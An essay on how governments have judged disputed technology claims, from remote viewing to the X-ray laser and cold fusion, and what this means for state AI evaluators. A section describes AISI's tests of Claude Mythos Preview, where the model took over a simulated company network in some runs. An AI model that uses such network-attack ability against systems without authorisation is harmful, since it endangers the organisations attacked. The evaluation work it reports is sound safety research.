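# How governments have assessed disputed breakthrough capability claims, and the lessons for state AI evaluation

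## Who judges disputed capability claims, and the two ways of being wrong

Governments often have to decide whether a new technology works. It may be a weapon that a rival seems to be building, a device that an inventor wants to sell, or an AI model that its developer says can do what no earlier model could. The decision affects budgets, secrecy rules and sometimes war plans, and the people who know most about the technology usually have a stake in it. The state bodies that now test AI models face a version of this problem, with several of the same handicaps as their predecessors. Their one large advantage over most of those predecessors is that they can often run the technology themselves.

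A *capability claim* is a statement that a device, method, programme or AI model can do a particular thing under stated conditions. The *claimant*, such as an inventor, contractor or AI developer, makes the claim and usually controls the evidence for it. The *assessor* is the public body or panel that judges the claim for a government. Most capability claims are easy to settle. If a manufacturer states how far a lorry goes on a full tank, a buyer can fill the tank and drive it to check. A claim becomes disputed when nobody can settle it that easily. The evidence is secret or held by the claimant, the claimant gains from a particular answer, and competent people who have examined the available evidence still disagree. Not every disputed claim has all three features, but the hard ones tend to.

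The polygraph is a good small example. In 1921 John Larson, a physiology student and police officer, built a machine that recorded a suspect's blood pressure as a continuous line during questioning. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that newspapers renamed it the "lie detector", to Larson's chagrin. August Vollmer, the police chief of Berkeley, California, adopted the machine early, partly because he hoped it would give police work some scientific standing. No one doubted that the machine recorded blood pressure, but the idea that it could detect lies was a capability claim, and many of the people repeating it wanted it to be true.

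### Three kinds of assessor

Intelligence agencies produce *intelligence estimates*, a government's written judgements of foreign capabilities. These draw on incomplete and partly secret evidence, such as intercepted messages, photographs, purchases and defectors' recollections. An agency can seldom examine the capability directly and cannot ask the rival for a trial, so its reasoning is often very indirect. From 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues and journal editors to hold back papers on nuclear fission, and some journals did. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that fission papers were disappearing from the *Physical Review*, and took this as confirmation that a weapon was a grave possibility. Kurchatov was a scientist, not a spy, but intelligence estimates contain many similar inferences from a gap in the record to a programme behind it.

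A *scientific panel*, a group of outside experts that a government convenes to judge a technical question, gets closer. It can question the claimant, read the data (if its members have the clearances) and redo the analysis. It rarely builds or runs anything, and it usually disbands once it has reported. It can establish what the evidence supports, but it can't control who acts on the finding. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1983 that there was "limited scientific evidence" for the polygraph's validity, and the National Academies examined the test's reliability again in 2003. The later report did much to keep polygraphs out of courtrooms, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Employers used the test widely, however. The 1983 report estimated that more than a million tests a year were given for hiring outside the federal government.

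A government test laboratory can examine the technology itself, so it can choose the conditions, repeat the trial, and look for failures that the claimant had no reason to look for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested nearly 200 face-recognition algorithms and found false matches a hundred times as frequent for images of Black men from West Africa as for white men from Eastern Europe. A panel reading the vendors' literature would have been unlikely to discover this. However, a laboratory can test only what it is given or can obtain, and its results hold only for the version and conditions it tested.

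### False acceptance and missed capability

All of these assessors can make two kinds of error. *False acceptance* is judging a capability real when it is not. *Missed capability* is judging a capability absent or distant when it is real or near. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, an assessor judges 100 claims, 20 of them true, under either a strict rule (accept only on very strong evidence) or a lax one (accept on suggestive evidence).

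| | Capability is real (20 claims) | Capability is not real (80 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessor judges it real** | Correct acceptance: strict 10, lax 18 | False acceptance: strict 2, lax 24 |
| **Assessor judges it absent or distant** | Missed capability: strict 10, lax 2 | Correct rejection: strict 78, lax 56 |

The strict assessor is rarely fooled but overlooks half of the real capabilities. The lax assessor overlooks only two, but 24 of the 42 claims it accepts are false. Both judge the same evidence and differ only in how strong it must be for them to accept a claim. Some true claims have weaker evidence than some false ones, so any threshold within that overlap rejects some true claims and accepts some false ones. A government that responds to a scandal by simply ordering its assessors to be tougher, or more open-minded, therefore lowers the chance of repeating the last mistake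 but raises the chance of the opposite one.

Better evidence reduces both kinds of error at once. With a test that true claims usually pass and false claims usually fail, an assessor might accept 18 of the 20 real capabilities and only 2 of the 80 false ones. Most arguments about being "sceptical" or "alarmist" are about how much evidence to require before accepting a claim, and they tend to draw attention away from how to get a better test.

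How probable a capability should be before a government treats it as real depends on how much harm each error would do. Let *p* be the probability that the capability is real, *F* the harm from a false acceptance and *M* the harm from a missed capability. Treating the claim as real does (1 − *p*) × *F* of harm on average, and treating it as unreal does *p* × *M*, so acceptance does less harm on average when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss would do nine times as much harm as a false acceptance, a government should prepare for the capability once its probability passes 10 per cent, even if its own assessor thinks it probably does not exist. This is a fairly strong reason for assessors to report the probability, because a yes or no answer mixes the evidence with someone's private view of how harmful each error would be.

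Claimants can also have an interest in making a capability look either stronger or weaker than it is. Inventors and contractors have mostly wanted assessors to believe their claims. An AI developer seeking investment wants the same, but one whose model may trigger a government review has a reason to let the model look weaker.

### The state evaluators in December 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it reports having more than 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models". It is a test laboratory that also advises the British and allied governments.

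Its American counterpart, part of NIST, began as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on its earlier assessments and agreements. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its official mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead *unclassified* evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and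 reported that it had stopped publishing its findings on models.

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. MeriTalk, a trade news outlet, dates the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to August 2024 and reports that they were later renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing with weaker safeguards helps evaluators avoid missing a dangerous capability, because a model's refusal does not show whether it could have carried out the request.

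CAISI also builds tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The company Scale AI developed it with CAISI, and the government chose the subject. Scale kept the questions from the models before testing, since a model that has trained on a test can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. The roughly 30 models tested generally answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent.

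The newest arrangement rests on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order set a 60-day deadline for creating a classified process to benchmark the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The same deadline applies to a voluntary framework through which developers can find out whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its release to "other trusted partners". Press accounts tend to shorten this to 30 days before release, but those partners may get a model well before the public does. The order also rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

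The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence and the protection of secret government systems, determines the threshold after consulting other officials, so an intelligence agency is now doing a test laboratory's work. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads the order as letting the director also decide on individual models. It objects that one office would then both write the standard and apply it, and that nobody outside would be equipped to catch a mistake. The order is less clear, because it leaves the decision on a particular model to "the Federal Government". But the concern about outside checks applies on either reading while the benchmark is classified.

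The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been shown a draft for comment. The White House would not disclose the contents, although the order does not classify the framework. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models (those whose developers do not release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model), requires secure storage and access logs during the review, and spreads the review across several officials. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them under freedom-of-information law, according to The Information's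 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

It is hard to tell how voluntary the scheme is in practice. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but would not name the participating companies. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), a story prompted by the laboratories' progress on the mathematics of encryption, reported that the agency had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities. It also lists ways a voluntary scheme could leave gaps. A major developer could decline to join,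 the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. Any of these could lead evaluators to miss a capability. The exclusion of open models may do the same, though CAISI and AISI test some of those separately.

### What past cases can and cannot support

Drawing lessons for these bodies from missiles, lie detectors and atomic bombs takes an argument, and the argument has premises that can fail:

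1. The cases available for study are a fair sample of the judgements that governments have made.
2. Someone who knows how a case ended can still tell good reasoning from bad in it.
3. The mistakes came from the assessor's situation (secret evidence, interested claimants, divided experts) more than from the particular technology.
4. State AI evaluators are in much the same situation.

If all four hold, AI evaluators are liable to the old mistakes, and the remedies that worked before deserve a trial.

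The known cases are not a fair sample. A missed capability tends to come to light when the rival tests the bomb. People rarely revisit a correct rejection, and a correct estimate may stay classified for decades because publishing it would expose the source. Failures are therefore over-represented by an unknown amount, so counting cases cannot give an error rate. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* grants that no historical case is a perfect analogy for AI, but concludes that researchers' voluntary moratoria have "rarely, if ever, proven sufficient", though its cases include only two, in nuclear physics and genetic engineering. A single well-documented case can still show, step by step, how a mistake happens.

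Hindsight is a subtler problem. Kurchatov's inference from the missing papers looks brilliant because the physicists were in fact working on a bomb. If they had only moved to radar work, the same inference would now look paranoid. A partial remedy is to rely on documents written before the outcome was known, and to ask whether the reasoning in each would have been sound even if the outcome had been different.

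The premise about the assessor's situation is the most defensible, at least for mistakes that recur in unrelated fields. If the same error appears with a blood-pressure machine and with face-recognition software, neither technology is probably the main cause. An error that appears only in estimates of missile numbers may be due to something specific to missiles.

AI evaluators resemble earlier assessors only partly. Cold War agencies could not fire a rival's missile on their own ranges unless they had captured one. CAISI did the equivalent in April 2026, when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and it later assessed another, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. An evaluator can run such a model thousands of times, vary the conditions, and let a second government repeat the work. For released models, the history of test laboratories is therefore a better guide than the history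 of estimates made from a distance.

When a government cannot run a model, it must rely on the developer's word or on the fragmentary evidence that intelligence agencies have always used. This may be the case for a foreign developer's closed model. It may also be the case for a domestic developer's strongest internal model, because the order ties government access to a planned release, and officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as near to release as possible. A model that a laboratory uses only in-house does not have to enter the review at all.

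## What exactly is claimed: an effect, a performance or a usable capability

Before a government tests a technology in its own laboratory or assesses it from intelligence, it has to decide what it is trying to establish. "It works" can mean at least four things, and people on both sides of a dispute tend to switch between them without noticing. Suppose an inventor offers a navy a new sensor for finding submarines.

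1. An *effect claim* is that something real happens at all. The sensor responds to a passing submarine, and the response is not just electrical noise.
2. A *performance claim* is that the effect reaches a stated size or reliability. The sensor picks up a submarine ten kilometres away, with no more than one false alarm a day.
3. A *field claim* is that the performance holds in real conditions. The sensor still manages ten kilometres in rough water, with ordinary sailors at the controls and a submarine captain who is trying to hide.
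4. A *consequence claim* is that all this changes what somebody can do. A rival can no longer keep its missile submarines hidden, for instance.

Each claim normally depends on the one before it, so the probabilities multiply:

P(consequence) = P(effect) × P(performance, given the effect) × P(field, given the performance) × P(consequence, given the field)

If the effect has a 50 per cent chance of being real and each of the three later steps has a 70 per cent chance, the probability of a useful sensor is about 17 per cent. A flawless laboratory proof of the effect doubles that to about 34 per cent. The sensor is still more likely not to exist, because the proof provides no new evidence about the other three steps. Success at a later step is much better evidence for the earlier ones. A navy that has caught twenty submarines with the sensor hardly needs a separate experiment to show that it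 responds to submarines.

The decision a government faces determines which claim an assessor should judge. A fair chance that an effect is real may be enough to justify a small research grant, but an admiral who wants to scrap half the patrol fleet needs the claim about the effect's consequences to be true.

### Remote viewing

Between 1972 and 1995, successive US agencies paid for work on remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe a place or object that the viewer has no normal way of knowing about. The CIA ran a programme until 1977. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, was directly involved from about 1985, later under the name Star Gate. In 1995 Congress asked the CIA to consider taking the programme over, and the CIA commissioned a review from the American Institutes for Research, a private non-profit organisation. The CIA asked for separate answers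 on whether the phenomenon was scientifically valid and whether it was useful. *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995) is worth studying because it reports a separate inquiry into each question.

They recruited two experts with opposite leanings to review the science. Jessica Utts, a statistician at the University of California, Davis, had published favourable work on the subject and worked with the programme. Ray Hyman, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, was a prominent sceptic. Both concentrated on the newest and best-controlled experiments. In a typical one, a viewer described a hidden photograph, and a judge who did not know the answer ranked five photographs by how well they fitted the description. Guessing would give the correct photograph an average rank of 3. Utts measured success by the effect size, (3 − average rank) / √2, which is the improvement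 over guessing in standard deviations of a single session's rank.

Over 455 sessions in the later laboratory the effect size was 0.23, so the true photograph had an average rank of about 2.7, slightly better than the 3 expected by chance. But the statistical evidence that the result is not luck grows with the square root of the number of sessions. Here 0.23 × √455 is about 4.9 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce less than once in a million such series. Over 20 sessions, the same viewers performing equally well would have scored only about one standard deviation above chance, which would not have drawn attention. Running more trials can therefore make an experimenter almost certain that a very small effect exists, but it does not make the effect bigger.

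Utts's case also rested on consistency. Two experienced viewers scored 0.35 and 0.34 in the later laboratory, close to the 0.385 that the best group had averaged in the earlier one. In a related procedure called the ganzfeld, which puts the subject in a mildly altered state, four laboratories reported success rates of 32 to 37 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Utts argued that any hidden flaw would have to be different in each kind of experiment yet produce an effect of similar size, and saw little benefit in further experiments designed only to offer proof.

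Hyman (1995), in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, agreed that the results were not chance and admitted that he could not name a flaw that explained them. But he objected to concluding that the viewers were psychic. The experimenters had no theory of when psychic ability should appear and when it should not, so they inferred it by ruling out other explanations, and nobody could be sure of having thought of them all. He also worried that the judge was always Edwin May, the programme's director, who knew the viewers' habits. If one of them talked about bridges, May might know that this viewer used bridges to mean anything on water. The viewers, photographs and laboratory were largely the same each time too, and secrecy had kept other laboratories from trying to repeat the work. The results also looked less consistent on closer inspection, because recent ganzfeld experiments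 had succeeded with film clips and failed with still pictures, while one of the government experiments had found the reverse.

Utts replied that science often accepts an effect before anyone can explain it. The trial that linked aspirin to fewer heart attacks needed about 22,000 men, and no student could repeat it as a class exercise. This answers the demand for a mechanism well, but not the objection about the judge, because counting heart attacks does not depend on one person's reading of a vague description. Hyman seems to have been right on that point, and Utts herself agreed that independent judges should rescore the sessions. Mumford and colleagues similarly concluded that the experiments had produced a statistically significant anomaly, but that nobody had shown that a paranormal ability caused it.

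The performance claim had weaker support. May estimated that about 20 per cent of what a viewer reported was accurate, and there was no way to tell in advance which 20 per cent. When experimenters asked whether specific kinds of object were present or absent, instead of relying on an overall impression, the effect became weak or disappeared. An incident from the 1970s shows how easily people can confuse the effect and performance claims. A viewer who had only the map coordinates of a Soviet site at Semipalatinsk drew a large gantry crane that was really there. The official who checked the session wrote that the viewer must either have seen the crane by remote viewing or heard about it from someone, yet marked the session as unsuccessful because the wrong material far outweighed the crane. Utts attributed this to an expectation that a successful viewing should contain only accurate information.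 The official's two judgements are consistent, though, if the crane is treated as evidence about the effect and the errors as evidence about performance.

To assess the field and consequence claims, Mumford and colleagues interviewed seven representatives of agencies that had asked for viewings, three viewers and the programme manager. They also had ratings of forty viewings from 1994 and 1995. Accuracy averaged 3.0 on a six-point scale where 1 was best, and value averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale where 5 meant worthless. Two organisations gave noticeably better ratings, but their viewers had started with a lot of background information about the targets. The viewers also said that they sometimes altered their written reports to fit known facts, and that earlier managers had done the same. No user had ever based an operation on a viewing. Part of the problem was that intelligence work lacked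 two things viewers had in the laboratory, a familiar pool of *National Geographic* photographs to draw on and, usually, the right answer afterwards.

"Ever" is too strong, since the interviewers spoke only to people involved at the end of the programme. Still, the users' poor ratings are more convincing because people readily see matches in vague descriptions, which should have inflated the ratings. Hyman recounts how two psychologists, David Marks and Richard Kammann, tried to repeat the early experiments and found their judge astonished by how closely the descriptions fitted the sites, even though the judge had paired them with the wrong sites.

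The reviewers could therefore recommend closing the operational programme without settling whether anyone was psychic. Hyman pointed out that the reverse could happen as well. A viewer with no special powers but uncommonly good sense might be a real help to an analyst, so even proven usefulness would not have proved the effect. (He added that there were more efficient ways to obtain good sense.)

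### The X-ray laser

The argument about remote viewing was mostly over whether there was an effect. Almost everyone agreed that there was one in the case of the X-ray laser, and the trouble came from the claims people based on it.

Lasers are harder to make at shorter wavelengths. Optics & Photonics News explains that the excited atoms need more energy and hold it for less time, so an enormous amount has to arrive almost at once. Physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory that the University of California ran for the Department of Energy, tested the idea underground, using a nuclear explosion to supply that energy. The work became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's programme for shooting down ballistic missiles.

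In November 1985 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the instruments in these tests had a design flaw. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), investigated. According to its report *SDI Program* (1986), none of the critics named by the newspaper doubted that the device had lased, but they did question its power. The pulse was so intense that it interacted strongly with the instrument measuring it, and some of the power figures from past tests were inaccurate. Livermore presented results to SDI officials in June 1985 and presented revised ones in July. GAO agreed with the Department of Energy that the measurement problem was not a "design flaw", but said it could not explain why in an unclassified document.

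An error in measured power changes the performance claim but not the effect claim, because the device is still a laser. The figure that mattered for a weapon was brightness, *P* / Ω, where *P* is the beam's power and Ω is the solid angle of the cone it spreads into. The intensity on a target at distance *R* is *P* / (Ω*R*²), so an instrument that overstated the power fivefold would overstate the intensity fivefold at every range. The Department of Energy listed several possible jobs for the laser, from attacking rockets as they climbed to telling warheads from decoys, and each had its own technical requirements. Even an accurate brightness figure would therefore have meant little until someone said which job the laser was for.

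Edward Teller, the laboratory's co-founder, wrote to the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, in December 1983 that three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), Teller later explained that, as a theoretical physicist, he considered the basic scientific question to be whether an X-ray laser could be demonstrated, and that because it had been, what remained was "engineering". That definition treats every question beyond whether the effect exists as engineering, including whether the weapon is possible.

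Roy Woodruff, the associate director then in charge of nuclear design at Livermore, drafted a correction. In it he used a weaker phrase, "solid qualitative", for the agreement with predictions, and wrote that many physics questions were open and that no one had established a military use. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that Woodruff not send it. Batzel thought Keyworth knew the programme and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". Woodruff then circulated his own memorandum, in which he described two of the three factors as in "excellent quantitative agreement". Woodruff and Teller therefore differed less over the data than over how much anyone could promise from it.

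A year later Teller made larger promises in letters to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a much brighter design called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that one module the size of an executive desk could potentially destroy the whole Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles rose into its field of view. At the time Super-Excalibur was mainly a theoretical concept and had not undergone a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted another letter. He wrote that at current funding Livermore would not reach the brightness goal of even the original, dimmer design that century, and that a complete weapon would then take further years and several billion dollars. He called the desk-sized module "not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred that he not send the letter, partly because it discussed budgets. Woodruff briefed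 Nitze in person for about two hours but left nothing in writing.

The same mistake occurred with narrower technical terms. In April 1985 Lowell Wood, a Livermore physicist, told the director of the CIA that tests had reached a certain "intrinsic energy conversion efficiency". Woodruff objected that this was the efficiency of a single beam, so reaching it did not mean that a weapon with many beams was possible. He also doubted that the tests had reached it. The briefing relied on test results that Livermore later found to be incorrect.

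In 1987 an outside study group from the American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists, examined the wider question of lasers and particle beams as missile defences. It judged that at least a decade of intensive research would be needed before anyone could make an informed decision about how effective such weapons might be, and that many of the physical concepts behind the X-ray laser still needed validation.

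Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985, and his complaint eventually brought GAO back. In 1988 GAO reported that Livermore's official representatives, Woodruff among them, had made statements similar to most of those he objected to, and that the laboratory's scientists disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. GAO used the laboratory's official statements as its standard of comparison without verifying them, and an appendix makes clear that it did not determine whether either side was correct, so the report did not clear Teller. GAO also found that most of the scientists who gave an opinion on Super-Excalibur thought it "conceivable or not impossible" within a few years. Woodruff's own verdict, "not impossible, but very unlikely", fits that description too, so the finding does not distinguish his position from Teller's.

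The review also drew other criticism. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reported that Representative Fortney Stark had led a campaign for GAO to retract the review, which was described in the call for a retraction as "inaccurate, misleading, and biased". GAO declined and stood by its conclusion, and the United States never fielded an X-ray laser.

The government still had reason to consider the idea, because American satellites would be in danger if the Soviet Union could build such a laser. The Department of Energy used that possibility to justify speeding up the research. But an official weighing the danger needs to know roughly how likely it is, and "not impossible" can mean anything from a one-in-a-million chance to near certainty.

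### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it presented as too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Unlike the officials who received Teller's letters, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could run the model it was assessing. AISI published its test results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

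AISI used two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level attempts. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. Because these exercises test skills one at a time, AISI had also built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic.

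The effect claim is beyond dispute here, because a model could not complete 32 linked steps three times by luck. The performance figures need a little more care. If three runs completed all 32 steps and the average over ten was 22, the other seven averaged about 18, not far above the average for Opus 4.6. Much of the gap between the two models therefore comes from the three complete runs. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The rate also depends on how many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) each run can use. AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens and expected a higher cap to produce better results, because they were still improving at that point.

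On the field claim, AISI concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once somebody had told it to and given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulated network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. If the true success rate behind the "3 out of 10" result is 30 per cent and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try three times has about a 66 per cent chance of getting through at least once on a network where nobody notices the failures. A security team that notices the first failure may prevent further attempts.

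Mythos also failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and never properly reached the industrial part, so AISI drew no firm conclusion about its skill there. (It later retested the model.)

Commentators drew opposite conclusions from these results. In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, an article for the technology news site DIGIT, Quinn called the model "much-hyped" and judged that it fell short of the doomsday scenario Anthropic had implied. He stressed the seven unfinished runs, the failure on Cooling Tower and AISI's uncertainty about defended systems. He also cited an analysis by the website Tom's Hardware, which objected that Anthropic had extrapolated its claim of thousands of serious software flaws from fewer than 200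 manually checked reports.

Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* presented the same AISI evaluation as a warning that vindicated Anthropic's concern. It reported that British ministers Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis had written an open letter urging company boards to prioritise cybersecurity. An adviser at the security firm Huntress called the letter "an alarm bell".

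Each reading is right about a different claim. The sceptics were right that nobody had shown Mythos breaking into a well-defended organisation. Their inference that it could not do so was weaker, because AISI had not tested this. The evaluation also did not settle the argument about the thousands of flaws, because AISI had measured attacks in prepared exercises, not the discovery of unknown flaws in widely used software. A random sample of under 200 can support an estimate in the thousands, but Quinn does not report whether the sample was random.

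The alarmed reading was sound to the extent that the ministers' letter relied on it. The ministers advised strengthening basic security practices, which makes sense if a model can take over weakly defended networks, because many companies have such networks. That advice doesn't depend on the model being able to attack banks or power stations, but a headline about "unprecedented" attack capability can lead readers to assume that it can.

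Neither side had much evidence on the consequence claim, and the consequences probably differ between attackers. A state hacking agency already employs people who can do a 20-hour intrusion, so a model like Mythos mainly saves it labour, at least on targets this easy. A criminal group without such people might gain a new ability. AISI did not test the model with human attackers of either kind, so it could not measure this difference. AISI planned to test the field claim next, using simulated networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time.

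## How much evidence a surprising claim needs

Readers of AISI's results on Claude Mythos Preview disagreed partly because they were judging different claims. But people who judge the same claim and accept the same evidence can still disagree, because some found the claim more believable to begin with. Probability theory has a simple rule for how much the evidence should change each person's view.

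An assessor's *prior probability* is the probability they give a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong that evidence is. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule combines the two, and is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

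Suppose an assessor gives a new device a 1 per cent chance of working as claimed, which is odds of 1 to 99. The device then passes a trial that working devices are 20 times likelier to pass than others. The odds become 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17 per cent, so the claim is still probably false. Among 10,000 such devices, only 100 would work. If 80 per cent of those and 4 per cent of the rest passed the trial, 80 working devices would pass along with 396 that do not work.

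A colleague who initially gave the claim a 30 per cent chance of being true would end at about 90 per cent after the same trial. A second trial of equal strength would raise the first assessor's estimate from 17 to 80 per cent, so more evidence tends to bring the two estimates closer. This holds only if the second trial is independent of the first, since a trial that uses the same faulty instrument adds almost nothing.

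### Believing and acting

A government may have good reason to act on a claim even when the probability that it is true is only 17 per cent, which is too low to justify believing it. Acting is the better choice once the probability passes the threshold given earlier, *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss (*M*) would do 50 times as much harm as a false alarm (*F*), that threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. The assessor in the example should then tell the government that the device probably doesn't work and advise it to prepare in case the device does.

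Combining the threshold with Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence has to be before acting pays:

likelihood ratio needed = (*F* / *M*) × prior odds against the claim

How strong the evidence must be depends on the decision it has to support. Suppose an assessor gives a claim a 1 per cent chance of being true before seeing the evidence. If missing a true claim would do 50 times as much harm as acting on a false one, evidence only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false is enough to justify acting. If the two harms are equal, the evidence must be 99 times as likely. To be 95 per cent sure the claim is true, the assessor needs evidence nearly 1,900 times as likely.

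Anyone who can describe a big enough disaster can push the threshold close to zero. Teller argued somewhat like this in his letters about the X-ray laser. A government can protect itself by estimating *M* without the claimant's help, and by treating the threshold as a policy for all similar claims. If it acts at 2 per cent, only about one in 50 of the claims it acts on near that threshold will be real, so it needs the resources to act that often. It can also choose an action with a smaller *F*, such as paying for a better test.

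### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised this slogan in 1979, but the idea is much older. The philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony could establish a miracle only if its being false would be even more miraculous. The argument behind the slogan goes roughly like this:

1. What we already know makes some claims very improbable before any new evidence arrives.
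2. To make such a claim probable, the likelihood ratio must be larger than the odds against it.
3. Ordinary evidence has a modest likelihood ratio, because mistakes, wishful thinking and fraud produce reports of success even when a claim is false.
4. Ordinary evidence therefore cannot make these claims probable.
5. Assessors can tell which claims they are, and should demand more evidence for them.

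The second premise is arithmetic, and the third can be made exact. If laboratories in some field report a false success one time in 50, a single report cannot have a likelihood ratio above 50, however impressive its graphs are.

Critics of the slogan point out that people readily believe improbable things on ordinary testimony, such as a newspaper's report of the winning lottery number. The odds against that number were millions to one, but a misprint could have produced any of millions of others, so the newspaper was very unlikely to print this one by mistake. Reports of a surprising device are different because an inventor's errors and hopes tend to produce exactly the result the inventor announced.

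The fifth premise is the weakest. Sagan never said how improbable a claim must be to count as extraordinary, and people use the word for claims that contradict physics, claims unlike anything they have seen, and claims that would change the world if true. Only the first kind has to have a very low prior. Experts also misjudge what physics rules out. Suppose a physicist is 90 per cent sure that a law of nature forbids a device, and thinks the device has a one-in-ten chance of working if the law doesn't apply. The prior that the device works is then at least 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. Nobody can sensibly give a claim a prior of one in a million unless they are about that sure of their reason for doubting it.

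### Cold fusion

In March 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, whose hydrogen is the heavier form called deuterium. They measured more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could supply. The energy secretary, James Watkins, asked for an assessment, and a panel led by the chemist John Huizenga and the physicist Norman Ramsey wrote the Energy Research Advisory Board's report, *Cold Fusion Research* (1989).

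There were good reasons to think cold fusion very unlikely, and *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021) gives the distances involved. Two deuterium nuclei have to come within about 0.00001 nanometres of each other to fuse. In ordinary deuterium gas they are 0.074 nanometres apart, and a sun's mass of the gas would produce about one fusion a year. The theory was that palladium squeezed the nuclei together, but deuterium atoms inside palladium are at least 0.17 nanometres apart, farther than in the gas.

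The evidence of heat was weak. According to Greco, 13 of 18 experiments found no excess, and most of the positive results came from open cells, which let gas escape. Part of the current in an open cell splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, which carry energy away when they leave. The experimenter calculates that loss and allows for it in the energy balance. If some of the gas recombines inside the cell, it releases its energy as heat, which then appears as excess in the calculation. The reported excesses were much smaller than the allowance, so a modest amount of recombination could have produced them. Excess heat was therefore quite likely to appear in some experiments even without fusion, which keeps its likelihood ratio low.

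Looking for the products of fusion was a far more sensitive test than measuring heat. Each watt of fusion heat should come with about a trillion atoms of helium or tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen) every second, along with radiation that is easier to detect than the heat. Pons and Fleischmann reported a billion times too few neutrons to account for their heat. Several laboratories looked for helium in used electrodes, but none had reported any by the time the panel wrote. A few groups found extra tritium, but without the other particles that the known reaction produces.

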